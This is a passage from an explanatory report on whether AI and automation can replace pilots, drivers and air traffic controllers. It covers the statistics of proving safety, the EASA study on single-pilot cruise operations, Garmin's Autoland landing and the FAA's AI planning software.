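Suppose that an AI system really could cope with everything that pilots do. Its developer would still have to demonstrate this, which leads to a second argument for keeping the pilots:

- Nobody should remove an operator before showing that the replacement is safe enough.
- For an airliner's systems, "safe enough" means that each type of catastrophic failure occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
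- No practical amount of testing can show that.
- So the operator should stay.

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure while certifying Concorde. According to the FAA, they took the rate of severe accidents to be one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred types of catastrophic system failure and divided the limit equally among them, allowing 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

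If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free trial long enough that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing it. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ, which is about 3 billion hours for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would need a million years to accumulate 3 billion hours, and a fleet of a thousand would need a thousand years. If the average flight lasts two hours, all the world's airlines together would need about 39 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. In an example from driverless cars, an assessor who starts with one particular set of cautious beliefs cannot regain confidence after a single failure, however long the software then runs without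 another (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026)).

Cleverer testing doesn't solve the problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the first six fixes cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But each remaining bug caused failures more rarely than the one before, and at that pace finding the final one that mattered would have taken 340,000 years.

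The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Showing that such shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem.

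AI models that learned from similar data may share mistakes, which is a reason for caution about using one to check another. A pilot is probably a more independent check, though a faulty sensor can mislead both the pilot and the machine.

Certification relies on analysis instead. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and nothing can disable both at once, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Testers need only about 300,000 hours to check each pump. This method doesn't suit software faults because software doesn't wear out, so the FAA asks for a more rigorous development process where a fault would have worse effects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates from development data, on the grounds that nobody could have confidence in the results. In *Design for Validation*,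 Johnson and Butler recommend designing critical computers with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways, so that mathematical proof is manageable. A large neural network has many interacting parts and can fail in complex ways, which makes such proof difficult.

Pilots face a much looser standard. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If the crew can recognise a failure and the required action isn't too demanding, analysts can assume they will deal with it. The safety case for other parts of the aircraft therefore relies on the pilots. A failure that is tolerable with a crew on board might be catastrophic without one, so removing the crew would mean redoing the analysis of many systems that hadn't changed.

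Nobody has shown that human crews meet a target of 10⁻⁹, so a fairer comparison might be the accident rate they achieve. IATA puts it at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025. At two hours per flight, that is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about 90 times easier to demonstrate. The table shows how long a fleet of a thousand vehicles, each working 3,000 hours a year, would have to run without the given event. The road figures use the US rates in Kalra and Paddock's report and an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

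| What the fleet has to match | Rate | Event-free operation needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic system failure in an airliner | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years |
| Fatal airline accidents | 1 per 5.6 million flights | 17 million flights | 11 years |
| US road deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 3.7 years |
| Reported US road injuries | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 19 days |

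Road data accumulate faster than aviation data, mainly because crashes are much more common and many injure people without killing anyone, so researchers can count injuries before the first death. Companies can also put more cars than airliners into service because cars are cheaper.

These are minimum figures. A pilotless airliner exactly as safe as today's would have only a 5% chance of completing 17 million flights without a fatal accident, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. A stricter target also lengthens the trial. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a car required to be twice as safe as human drivers, with a further safety factor of two, would need 844 million failure-free miles. The airline benchmark is an average over good and bad airlines, and passengers on the best ones would be right to expect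 a higher standard.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to test self-driving cars over hundreds of millions of miles before releasing them to the public. Waymo instead put its cars into service gradually and collected most of the evidence afterwards. It has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to assess the death rate. This approach would be harder in aviation because, as long as a pilot is on board, the flight record is evidence about the pilot and the machine together, and investigators have to reconstruct what the machine would have done alone.

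Evidence of past safety also loses value when circumstances change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated safely through the winter and now faces summer conditions. An assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 failure-free winter situations as about 120 summer ones. The example assumes that the car's software stays the same, and they leave software updates, which are routine for driverless cars, to future work.

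Some researchers object that counting miles alone ignores the care that went into the design. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a posting to a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without good reasons to believe it was safe, and that driving adds to that initial confidence, though it concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. *CUBICS* (2026) also favours combining different kinds of evidence, because demonstrating safety against the rarest catastrophes by mileage alone is impractical.

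Better AI won't shorten the trials much, because their length depends on how rare failures must be, not on how capable the machine is. Better mathematical verification might, but a proof needs an exact definition of correct behaviour, and nobody has one for a task such as recognising a closed road. The difficulty of proving safety is therefore still a reason to replace airline pilots slowly, if at all. It can't justify keeping them forever, because evidence continues to accumulate. For ordinary city driving, it is already a much weaker argument.

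### The work that automation creates

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that a machine cannot take over a task without changing the rest of the job. "MABA-MABA" is short for "men are better at, machines are better at", the kind of list Fitts's 1951 report made famous. In their view, automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. An autopilot, for example, holds an altitude for the crew, but someone has to programme it, check that it does what the crew intended, and take over if it doesn't. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automation may expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them.

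This is an argument against replacement only if people have to do the new tasks. Often they do, but they may be different people, in different places or in different numbers. Automatic lifts need mechanics but no lift operators. Waymo's remote assistants do work that didn't exist when every taxi had a driver, but Waymo has far fewer of them than cars.

It matters whether a new task grows with the number of vehicles or can be shared across a fleet. Watching one aircraft's instruments occupies a person for the whole flight, but correcting a software fault takes about the same effort for ten aircraft as for ten thousand. Lutat cites the roboticist Missy Cummings, who warns that maintaining AI is as important as creating it, and that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. Both warnings imply more work for engineers, but neither is a reason for an airline to keep a second pilot.

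Sami Makaleinen, an AI ethicist, made a version of this argument that is harder to answer. At a conference covered by Communications of the ACM, Makaleinen objected that the industry was planning to remove a pilot without accounting for everything pilots do, such as keeping each other calm, coordinating the cabin crew's response to disruptive passengers, and noticing when a colleague is becoming ill. The flight engineer's habit of watching both pilots was similar. But a careful study could identify such tasks and find other ways to do them, so this is an argument for studying the job before removing it.

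Much better AI would do some of the new work itself, including diagnosing its own faults. The central observation would still hold, because changing the tools changes the work of whoever is left. It is good evidence that roles will change, but it doesn't show how many people will still have them.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision may kill people, someone has to be able to answer for it, which can mean explaining it to investigators, losing a licence or going to court. Software can't be punished, so many people conclude that a human operator has to stay.

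Somebody must be accountable, but it doesn't have to be the operator. If an automatic lift injures a passenger, its owner, the maintenance firm and the manufacturer can be held accountable. When Waymo's cars drove into a freeway construction closure, California restricted the company. Even an airline captain is responsible for only part of what happens on a flight, since the manufacturer is responsible for the design and the airline for maintenance and training.

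Keeping an operator mainly to take responsibility can also be unfair. A pilot with only 15 seconds to override a machine's decision to climb would have to answer for that decision despite having little chance to change it. The manufacturer could then blame the pilot, though having one on board would have made the passengers very little safer.

Accountability is a better argument for keeping an operator when the operator may need to break rules. Holbrook and colleagues quote the US regulation that lets a pilot in command deviate from the rules as far as necessary in an emergency requiring immediate action. The regulation relies on one identifiable person's judgement at the time. The designers of a pilotless aircraft would have to either specify in advance which rules the software may break and when, or let the software decide. Regulators have little experience of approving software that makes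 such decisions.

A remote supervisor could hold the same power if the radio link were reliable and the emergency left enough time. Sometimes these conditions would not be met, and the company would then have to accept responsibility for whatever its software chose. Legislators could allow that arrangement with today's technology, or still refuse it if the technology were much better. However much AI improves, a person or company would still need to be accountable, but accountability does not require that person to be on board.

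### What the operator costs

Another argument for keeping pilots is that they cost each passenger little, while an accident can kill hundreds of people. Even a small safety benefit therefore seems to justify the expense. A taxi driver's pay, by contrast, has to come from one fare at a time. The table compares the two jobs using round, assumed figures for pay and prices.

| Illustrative figures | Taxi ride | Seat on a two-hour flight |
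|---|---|---|
| Cost of operators per hour | $25 for one driver | $400 for two pilots |
| Fares that cover it | 2 rides an hour | 150 seats |
| Cost of operators per fare | $12.50 | $5.33 |
| Assumed fare | $20 | $200 |
| Operators' share of the fare | About 60% | About 3% |

With these figures, replacing the driver with a remote assistant who earns the same wage and covers 43 cars would cut the cost of operators from $12.50 to about 30 cents per ride. The company would have to spend part of the saving on sensors, depots and support staff, but it could still offer much lower fares. Removing one of the two pilots would save $2.67 per seat, a saving that few passengers would notice.

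At $400 per flight, removing one pilot from each of the 38.7 million flights in 2025 would have saved airlines about $15 billion, before the cost of new equipment or ground support. A pilot shortage increases the incentive to cut crews because it pushes up pay and leaves aircraft idle. The European Cockpit Association told Communications of the ACM that it expects continued commercial pressure to reduce crews.

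Weighing costs against lives might not even favour keeping the second pilot. Suppose that removing one pilot doubled the rate of fatal accidents, adding one for every 5.6 million flights. Airlines would save $2.2 billion over that many flights. By IATA's five-year averages, a fatal accident kills about 33 people on board, so airlines would save about $68 million per additional death, several times what governments usually consider worth spending to prevent one. The calculation leaves out the lost aircraft, deaths on the ground and passengers' fear of flying, and better estimates of pilots' pay would change the result. But it shows that a small cost per ticket is not enough to protect the position. The requirement for an equivalent level of safety protects it better because it doesn't let airlines trade deaths for savings, and EASA has found that they can't yet demonstrate equivalent safety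 with one pilot in cruise.

Companies have the strongest incentive to remove operators from small vehicles, such as taxis, air taxis and delivery drones, and far less to gain from removing an airline pilot. A pilot paid $200 an hour costs each passenger $50 an hour in an air taxi carrying four people, but only $1.33 in an airliner carrying 150, and cheaper AI would widen that difference.

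## Can an airliner be flown as safely with one pilot as with two?

Airlines put a third or fourth pilot on their longest flights so the crew can take turns sleeping. Some aircraft manufacturers think two pilots could be enough. Under their proposal, called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on the flight deck from take-off to landing.

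The two ideas differ most when a pilot collapses. Under eMCO, a second pilot is on board and can take over within minutes, and an airliner in cruise can usually fly on autopilot for that long. With only one pilot on board, a machine or someone on the ground would have to land the aircraft.

On long flights, eMCO would replace the relief pilot and change the roles of the two who remain. At $200 an hour, removing a third pilot from a twelve-hour flight with 300 passengers would save about $8 per passenger. European guidance already lets one pilot at a time nap for up to 45 minutes, so the change is less abrupt than it sounds, although the manufacturers' rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes.

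### The study for EASA

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German national aerospace centres to find out whether eMCO could offer an equivalent level of safety. In June 2025, Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalence "can currently not be demonstrated".

Rutten and colleagues worked through 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, asking what the second pilot contributes and whether equipment or a procedure could do the same. If the aircraft strays from its target speed, for example, the lone pilot has to correct the speed at once, work out which of several warnings matters, and wake a colleague. Nobody else is there to check the diagnosis, so they would not call the arrangement equally safe without some other check.

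The evidence came from published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. For the first experiment, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025) recruited nine crews to fly an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. For the second, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, 2025) used an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. They planned for ten crews to fly two versions of the scenario each, but after ten months of advertising only five crews had agreed to take part, and each flew one version.

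| | A350 experiment | A320 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 pilots in nine crews | 10 pilots in five crews |
| Who rested | The captain | The first officer |
| Whether the resting pilot slept | No, the captain waited outside the simulator | Yes, in the cockpit seat |
| Emergencies | A sick passenger; the failure of two hydraulic systems | A closed destination airport, then an engine fire |

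Neither experiment included crews who flew the same flight with both pilots at the controls throughout. The researchers therefore could not tell how often the problems they saw when one pilot flew alone would also have occurred with two.

### Losing the cross-check

Airline pilots continually check each other's decisions and actions, which is the most obvious safeguard that eMCO removes. The study's best-known example is a wrong choice of airport.

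In one A350 scenario, a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires had passed close to Lisbon when a passenger lost consciousness, recovered, and then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, strong crosswinds closed Lisbon airport. One first officer, alone at the controls, decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing the closure, and the crew changed the destination to Faro after the captain returned. Rutten and colleagues cite the case in the final report as evidence that a single pilot's decisions are vulnerable.

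The details weaken this evidence. According to Rutten and colleagues' A350 report, the first officer spotted the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain. The change added only a few minutes to the flight. In another crew, the returning captain was the one who first chose Lisbon and overlooked the closure. So a second pilot can make the same mistake, though having to explain a decision to someone is a good way to find the flaw in it. Ordinary software could also have checked the chosen airport against the list of closures, and several pilots asked for such a tool.

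The broader pattern is more persuasive. In eight of the 18 A350 runs, the first officer chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. The crew later changed four of those choices, in one case because the runway was too short for an aircraft with damaged hydraulics. Joint decisions were not always clearly better, however. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which ruled out every nearby airport and left London, about an hour further away, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether this was caution or an oversight.

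Some results favoured the lone pilots. All nine switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, although with so few pilots this result is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 28%. Many read their checklists aloud to make up for the missing colleague. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure but noticed when another alarm sounded.

### Waking up

People think less clearly for a while after they wake, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot who has just woken may therefore be of limited use for much of an emergency.

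The A320 experiment tested this directly. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours of sleep on average, and the first officers went to sleep at half past six. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the same engine fire 40 minutes after the rest ended.

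| Average time from fire warning to | Rest interrupted (three crews) | Rest completed (two crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The interrupted crews were no slower at the urgent steps. The large gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes on a step that Rutten and colleagues don't regard as time-critical.

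However, in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. This doesn't show in the timings because the captain managed, though he reported that it took more effort. There are two other reasons not to conclude that sleep inertia is harmless. The first officers whose sleep the researchers could measure woke from light sleep, which causes less grogginess than waking from deep sleep. Sleep inertia also generally affects accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed.

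A simple precaution is to bar the resting pilot from acting until the grogginess has passed. In the A350 experiment the ban lasted 15 minutes, and in 11 of the 18 runs the returning captain broke it by entering data or joining in decisions. The captains had not been asleep, which may have made them less patient, but several pilots said a fixed waiting time would be unrealistic in real flights too. The captain is responsible for the aircraft and will not want to sit and watch an emergency. Letting pilots judge their own recovery isn't a good alternative, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

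Even a few minutes would be far too long if an airliner suddenly lost cabin pressure at 35,000 feet. People on board would have about 15 to 30 seconds before they could no longer act usefully. Rutten and colleagues consider it unclear whether the sleeping pilot could wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Equipment can start the emergency descent automatically, but if both pilots passed out, nobody would be able to deal with the cause of the pressure loss.

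### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

In a 1971 simulator study in which pilots pretended to be impaired, the colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation, such as confused or inappropriate behaviour. The times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. The final report treats the average as the standard that an automatic monitor should match.

No single device can yet reliably detect that a pilot is incapacitated, according to EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management*. Cameras can track a pilot's eyes but struggle with sunglasses and changing light. Chest electrodes measure heart rate well, but pilots are unlikely to agree to wear them. Any such device will raise many false alarms if it is set to be sensitive, and if it is set to avoid them, it may take several minutes to report that a pilot is asleep. Some Boeing aircraft already issue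 an alert when the crew hasn't touched certain controls for a set time, but in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a collapsed pilot would then go undiscovered for seven and a half minutes on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Sudden collapse is so rare that it is probably not the main danger. EASA's report gives an upper estimate of about one per million flight hours for pilots aged 55 to 64, and a lower one for younger pilots. Suppose a failure requiring prompt action by a pilot occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and the resting pilot needs 35 minutes to become fully useful. If collapses and failures are independent, a failure would follow a collapse within those 35 minutes about once in 17 billion flight hours. That is well within the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic system failure,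 although the true figure would be worse because some events, such as a loss of cabin pressure, can cause both.

Milder impairment is much more common. The project's online survey in late 2023 drew 6,645 complete responses from European pilots, and 6,300 of these contained usable answers about incapacitation. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a specific type of incapacitation, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned stomach illness. Many of those who mentioned fatigue had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so.

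Pilots surveyed for *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average. That is roughly 2,000 times the highest estimate for sudden collapse in pilots under 65. The figure is unreliable because the pilots relied on memory, the survey didn't define "subtle", and a few pilots gave extreme answers, one equivalent to 160 cases a year. But even if it were a hundred times too high, impairment that a colleague might notice would still be far more common than collapse.

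eMCO could make such impairment more likely. In the A320 experiment, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several said they thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The conditions exaggerated the problem, since the captains had hardly slept and were not allowed coffee or food. Without a comparison flight, it is also impossible to separate the effect of being alone from that of being up since the middle of the night. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), writing in an aviation medicine journal, argue that data from today's long flights with extra pilots can't settle the question either, because those flights don't leave anyone alone and bored for hours.

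### Workload and toilet breaks

The lone pilots coped with the workload better than one might expect. After each A350 run, they rated its mental demand from 0 to 10. The median rating for the medical emergency was 3.0 while they were alone and 4.0 after the captain returned. For the hydraulic failures, it was 7.9 with one pilot and 6.8 with two. While alone, two of the nine pilots rated the hydraulic failures 10, and two others rated them 0.

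Much of this success was due to the aircraft. The A350's autopilot kept working after both hydraulic systems had failed, and the displays led the pilot through the necessary steps. Several participants said the same failures would have been much harder to manage alone in an older Airbus. The researchers had also chosen failures that the aircraft could diagnose by itself, and some crews thought an ambiguous fault would have been a harder test.

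The returning captains didn't seem to have lost track of the situation. They rated their situation awareness higher than the first officers rated theirs, with medians of 47 and 33 out of 70 in the first part of the hydraulic scenario. This is weak evidence, since a captain who has missed something may not know it, and these captains had been awake all along.

The lone pilot also has to decide when to wake the other. During the medical emergency, four of the nine first officers called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the fourth message, when a diversion had become unavoidable. Calling early tended to reduce their workload, but several participants said that in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain for a possible false alarm.

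Toilet breaks are another obstacle. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, but the other pilot's rest period could last two and a half hours. The pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in, because unexpected turbulence could injure anyone standing up. A pilot who can't wait has to wake the other. If the need is too urgent to let the other pilot's sleep inertia pass first, the aircraft has one pilot away from the controls, whom Rutten and colleagues count as incapacitated, and one who is still groggy.

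Shorter rest periods would help, and most of the A320 pilots favoured them, but pilots would benefit less from each rest. In the A320 experiment, the first officers had 130 minutes to sleep in a 150-minute period, and they slept for 99. A 100-minute period would leave them 80 minutes, and they would need about 15 of those to fall asleep.

### How much the conclusion proves

The applicant has to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, so a lack of evidence counts against the proposal. That is a sensible rule for approving aircraft, but a finding that equivalent safety "cannot be demonstrated" doesn't show that eMCO is dangerous. The researchers would have had to reach the same conclusion about an arrangement slightly safer than today's if nobody had yet measured its safety. eMCO might even be safer in one respect, because a pilot who had slept could be more alert for the landing, but the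 researchers could not tell whether this would happen.

The researchers also had not seen the equipment they were assessing. Manufacturers said eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the briefing when the resting pilot returns, but gave no details, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. The systems may be good, and companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, but regulators can't give credit for safeguards they haven't been allowed to examine.

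The study also left out any relaxation of the limits on pilots' working hours, and its economic analysis found that eMCO would bring costs but little benefit under the current limits. Airlines would save money mainly if regulators let two pilots fly routes that now require three or four. Those two pilots would need their planned rest to complete the flight legally, so waking a colleague could mean landing short of the destination. Participants in the A350 experiment worried that this would discourage pilots from asking for help, so the version of eMCO that airlines want may be riskier than the one tested in the simulator.

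Two of the main problems, detecting incapacitation and replacing the cross-check, depend on technology and could improve quickly. In mid-2025, Rutten and colleagues judged that a machine could check predictable tasks but certainly not every decision. More capable AI could check more decisions. It can't shorten sleep inertia or remove a pilot's need for toilet breaks, but it could reduce how much a newly woken pilot has to do.

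EASA accepted the conclusion "within the limits of the research" and noted that it was based on the current cockpit. The agency said it had expected this result, since it had already made clear that eMCO would require cockpit changes. According to EASA's incapacitation report, Airbus says it already has part of what is needed in autopilots that keep working after serious failures. Some Airbus aircraft can also fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres and begin an emergency descent automatically. These functions would keep an aircraft safe while the resting pilot woke up, but they don't detect a pilot's confusion or bad decisions.

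EASA has not ruled out eMCO permanently. In the 2025 edition of its safety plan, it redirected the rulemaking towards better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and it says any later move to smaller crews would depend on data from those flights. European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

### Jets that already fly with one pilot

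Outside the airlines, regulators already allow one pilot to fly some small jets, including certain Cessna Citations. They require equipment such as a working autopilot, and accept a greater risk partly because fewer people are on board. In a September 2026 notice on Citation jets, the FAA reported that the accident rate was twice as high with one pilot as with two.

If a second pilot prevented half of all accidents, that would explain the doubling, but other differences could also explain it. Owners often fly their own jets alone, while companies tend to employ two professionals. For example, owners might have three times as many accidents per hour as professionals, and fly 70% of the single-pilot hours but 10% of the two-pilot hours. The single-pilot accident rate would then be double the two-pilot rate even if a second pilot made no difference.

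The raw comparison could instead understate the value of a second pilot if operators assign two pilots to the more difficult flights. The estimate also depends on accurate counts of the hours flown with one pilot and with two, and records of private flying are generally less complete than those of airline flying. A fair test would compare single-pilot and two-pilot crews with similar experience, flying the same model of jet on similar flights.

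The notice is more relevant to single-pilot operations than to eMCO. Most accidents happen near airports, where an eMCO flight would have two pilots at the controls. A higher accident rate for single-pilot Citations during landing, for example, would be of little use in estimating the risk of leaving an airline pilot alone over the Atlantic.

Older US figures clearly show that a second pilot can save a flight when the other is incapacitated. From 1980 to 1989, investigators recorded 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and in every case the other pilot landed safely. The 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot, according to Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot operations. The charter figures probably overstate the danger, because cases without a crash were less likely to be recorded. The airline figures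 are harder to dismiss, because hundreds of people might have died if even a few of those 51 aircraft had carried only one pilot and no machine that could land them.

### Accidents that pilots prevent

Accident rates also leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by a working group of US regulators and industry experts, estimates that crews deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. The group drew on observations of ordinary flights as well as accidents, and concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks in this way and that the aviation system depends on it.

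In a 2019 study for NASA, Holbrook and colleagues used interviews, pilot reports and recorded flight data to examine how pilots do this. They focused on how crews anticipate problems, monitor the flight, respond to trouble and learn from it. Much of this happens before anything has gone wrong. If a crew expects a late change of runway and prepares for it, a safety database won't show what they did, because there is no incident to record.

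This work makes a strong case for having a capable pilot on board but a weaker one for having two, because it attributes successes to the crew as a whole. A lone pilot would handle most malfunctions well, as the nine pilots in the A350 simulator did with the failed hydraulics. Nobody has measured how often two pilots succeed where one would have failed, which we would need to know to judge single-pilot operations.

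Even a tiny difference in safety could be important. Suppose crews worldwide handle malfunctions on about 7.7 million flights a year. If a lone pilot had an accident on one in a million of those flights where two pilots would not have, there would be about eight more accidents a year, on top of the 51 in 2025. No simulator study could detect a difference that small. Airlines could get closer to measuring it by recording how often one pilot corrects the other on ordinary two-pilot flights, and estimating what would have happened without the correction.

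### The King Air that landed itself

In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system took over a Beechcraft King Air in a real emergency over Colorado and landed it. The aircraft, a twin-engined turboprop, was carrying two pilots and no passengers. Autoland can fly and land a small aircraft when the pilot is unable to. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start itself, for instance when the pilot stops responding.

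The King Air lost cabin pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland then engaged automatically. It chose an airport near Denver, announced the emergency over the radio in a synthetic voice, flew the approach, landed and stopped on the runway. The pilots were conscious throughout and could have switched Autoland off, but they let it continue and monitored it. According to the aircraft's operator, they did so because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed.

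Autoland did more than an ordinary autopilot, which depends on a crew to choose the destination and set up the landing. For an aircraft with one pilot, it provides much of what the second pilot provided in those 51 airline cases. But a single success can't show how reliable it is, and this time two people were ready to intervene if it made a mistake.

The system also wrongly reported to controllers by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The error did no harm, because the pilots were content to let the system land. With eMCO, such a false alarm would wake the resting pilot and end the rest period. If it happened often, crews would learn to distrust the monitor, and manufacturers would still have to build one that recognises an impaired pilot as reliably as a colleague does.

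## Which parts of air traffic control is AI taking over?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and organise the traffic between airports. In 2026 the FAA began using AI for part of this work, mainly for planning before aircraft take off. People still make nearly all the decisions once aircraft are in the air. Researchers in Britain are developing software that could make those decisions, but so far it has controlled only simulated aircraft.

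### From months ahead to the last few seconds

Air traffic control work varies with how far ahead people have to plan. Hours or days before a flight, traffic managers compare the expected number of flights with what the airports and airspace can handle. If a thunderstorm is likely to halve an airport's capacity, they can hold some aircraft at their departure airports and reroute others. A mistake at this stage usually causes delays, and there is often time to correct it.

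Sector controllers each manage a block of airspace, called a sector, and plan its traffic minutes ahead. They put aircraft in order, plan climbs and descents, and agree with the next sector's controller on the height and heading at which each aircraft will arrive.

Controllers also have to keep aircraft apart from moment to moment. At cruising heights, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If a controller first noticed the two head-on airliners in the earlier collision example when they were 20 miles apart, the controller would have one minute before the airliners broke this limit.

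| When | Task | Software in use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to hours ahead | Match flights to capacity | The FAA's SMART system forecasts congestion and suggests new routes and times | Traffic managers |
| Minutes ahead | Order aircraft, plan climbs and handovers | Conflict-detection tools warn that aircraft may come too close | The controller |
| Now | Keep aircraft apart in the air and on runways | Surveillance displays and alarms | The controller |
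| Last seconds | Avoid a collision | Equipment on board tells pilots to climb or descend | The pilots |

Flight crews must already follow anti-collision equipment over a controller's instructions in the last seconds before a possible collision. If the equipment tells a crew to climb while the controller tells them to descend, the crew must climb. But this equipment is conventional automation with one narrow task.

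For the tasks in the middle of the table, software warns controllers but doesn't tell them what to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) found no system in operation that automates controllers' decisions, despite more than fifty years of research. Controllers also have to interpret the warnings. In *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), a British controller said that at least half of the possible conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts".

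The FAA is also installing a tool that helps controllers track aircraft and vehicles on runways in poor visibility. By September 2026 it had installed the tool at 100 of 220 planned airports, according to *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone* (2026). But a correct warning can still come too late. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Controllers had seen warnings at least 20 seconds earlier and tried to alert both aircraft, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*.

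### The FAA's planning software

On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, whose planning software airlines already used. The contract covers two connected systems.

The first, Flow Management Data and Services, will replace the ageing traffic management system over five years, according to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*. Managers at the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, will use it to balance traffic against capacity. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) says the system combines flight plans, airline schedules and live positions to estimate where there will be too much traffic, and works out local detours around severe weather.

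The second, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is an addition to the first and the part that the FAA promotes as AI. It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers available, to suggest changes to routes and departure times. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said in Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that no FAA facility had a single view of the whole national airspace.

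Many of the suggested changes will be small. Quartz (2026) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the software could flag problems as far as 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes. Suppose an airport can land 60 aircraft an hour, and airlines have scheduled 66 between eight and nine o'clock but only 50 in the following hour. By nine, aircraft would be waiting about six minutes to land. If the airlines spread the arrivals out in advance, no flight would have to move by more than about six minutes, and the aircraft would wait at the gate instead of burning fuel in the air.

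SMART mostly looks for conflicts between schedules and capacity, such as the 66 arrivals above. The FAA says it predicts "potential conflicts before they occur," which is easy to misread because controllers use "conflict" to mean two aircraft that are going to come too close. SMART wouldn't have warned anyone about the helicopter near Reagan National.

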